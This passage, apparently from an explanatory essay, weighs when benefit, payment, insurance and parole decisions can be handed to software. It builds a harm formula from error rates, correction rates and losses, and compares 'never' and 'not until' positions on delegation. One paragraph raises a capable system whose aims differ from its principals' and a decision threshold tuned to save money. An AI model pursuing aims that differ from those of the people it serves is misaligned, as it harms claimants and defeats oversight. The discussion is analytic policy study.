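| | Blocked card payment | Benefit cut |
|---|---|---|
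| Decisions (*N*) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful adverse decisions (*w*) | 1% | 5% |
| Not corrected in time (*u*) | 5% | 80% |
| Loss per case (*L*) | £20 | £3,000 |
| Uncorrected harm | £10,000 | £1,200,000 |
| Harm per decision | £0.01 | £120 |

Each benefit decision does 12,000 times as much uncorrected harm. The error rate is only five times as high, and the rest of the difference comes from slower correction and larger losses. Better software alone might therefore be a poor remedy. Halving the benefit system's error rate would still leave £600,000 of harm.

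The agency could instead have officials read each file before it stops a payment. If the software proposes 1,500 cuts, of which 500 are wrong, reading the files at twenty minutes each would take 500 hours and cost £15,000 at £30 an hour. If the officials caught only 40% of the wrongful cuts, the harm would still fall to £720,000. The net benefit would be £465,000, before counting any justified cuts they might wrongly cancel.

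The hardest input to find is usually *u*. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* treats a low appeal rate combined with a high success rate as a sign that wrongful refusals go uncorrected. The pattern justifies suspicion but fits almost any value of *u*. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed 11.5% of refusals and won 80.7% of those appeals. Suppose every successful appeal corrected a real mistake. If 1% of the unappealed refusals were also wrong, about 9% of wrongful refusals went uncorrected. If half of the unappealed refusals were wrong, about 83% of wrongful refusals went uncorrected. An insurer can narrow this range only by re-examining refusals that nobody appealed.

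The formula leaves out the respect owed to the person. If Leon's refusal is correct, it adds nothing to *w*, although on Susienka's view a refusal by software still wrongs him. The total is also the same whether 400 families lose £3,000 each or 1.2 million people lose £1 each. And the formula omits the harm from wrongful approvals and from making people wait, which anyone comparing software with officials has to add.

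### Which tests work together

No single test gets all these cases right, and the public doesn't seem to rely on just one either. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. They found that five fairly independent qualities together predicted which uses people accepted: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability.

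The formula helps show how the seven tests fit together. Severity concerns *L*. Reversibility and the chance to go elsewhere both affect *u*, because a refused borrower who gets the same loan from another bank the next day has lost little. Estimating *w* and *u* requires measurement. Waiting belongs on the other side of the comparison, with the harm that software prevents.

Severity and reversibility are therefore best judged together. A serious loss may be tolerable if someone reliably reverses it within hours, and so may a small permanent one, but a serious loss that nobody reverses in time is a strong reason for a person to decide first. The exception is when waiting would do even more harm, as with the eye test. For benefits and permits, the rule on granting and refusing is a practical shortcut, provided a wrongful approval harms mainly the institution.

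The formula is harder to apply to discretionary decisions. When officials have to decide whether someone "deserves" a grant, they may disagree about which refusals are wrong, so *w* has no agreed value. A legislature can replace the judgment with a clear rule or leave it to people. Training a model on past decisions does neither, because the model applies a fixed rule that nobody chose.

### "Never" or "not until"

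Most of these tests rule out delegation only until problems such as errors, slow corrections or missing measurements are fixed. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) defend a stricter position in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They argue that public authority is legitimate only if a person can bear responsibility for using it and face removal or other sanctions. Software can't do that, however good its decisions are, so they conclude that a person must take part in every government decision that determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or needs moral judgment that nobody can specify in advance.

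One objection is that people are already responsible because they wrote the software's rules. Engin and colleagues reply that rules written in advance are inadequate for the decisions that cannot be delegated. That is convincing for decisions that need moral judgment, but not for those that meet only their other criteria. For example, cancelling a residence permit on a fixed date can be coercive and hard to undo even though the rule covers every case. Read literally, their criteria would also cover parking fines, because fines are coercive. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each area to later work.

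Engin and colleagues concede that software can be more consistent and easier to inspect than officials, but answer that this doesn't change who is responsible. They also warn that the better a system becomes, the less anyone can meaningfully second-guess it. Requiring people to make the decisions could lead to more mistakes. Suppose software would wrongly keep 50 people in prison and a parole board would wrongly keep 80. Engin and colleagues wouldn't accept a board that just signs the software's decisions, but a board that really decides would wrongly keep 30 more people in prison. Anyone who says such decisions should never be fully delegated has to accept those additional mistakes or show that they won't happen.

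*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), Friis and Riley's survey of occupations, reports a score of 5.62 out of 7 for moral repugnance towards automating the work of administrative law judges and hearing officers, who decide many benefit appeals. That is almost the same as the score for marriage and family therapists (5.64) and far above that for file clerks (2.17). The scores measure how strongly people object, but not whether they would still object if they knew how many mistakes were made with and without automation. If the objection is about respect for the person affected, Susienka's position suggests a softer rule, "never without that person's agreement", which some people may well give.

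A "not until" rule needs more than proof that the software is accurate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that handing a decision to a more capable system can still be a mistake if the system's aims differ from one's own. Differing aims don't always rule out delegation, since people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. But a claimant has good reason to worry about even accurate software if its owner has set the decision threshold to save money.

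The institution must also be able to take the decision back. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends keeping a register of every delegated task, with its reasons and error history, and making it easy to return a task to people. It recommends this because organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more. Arkansas had no such way to return decisions to people when a judge stopped its care algorithm. An agency that wants software to make serious decisions should therefore keep enough trained staff to make those decisions without the software.
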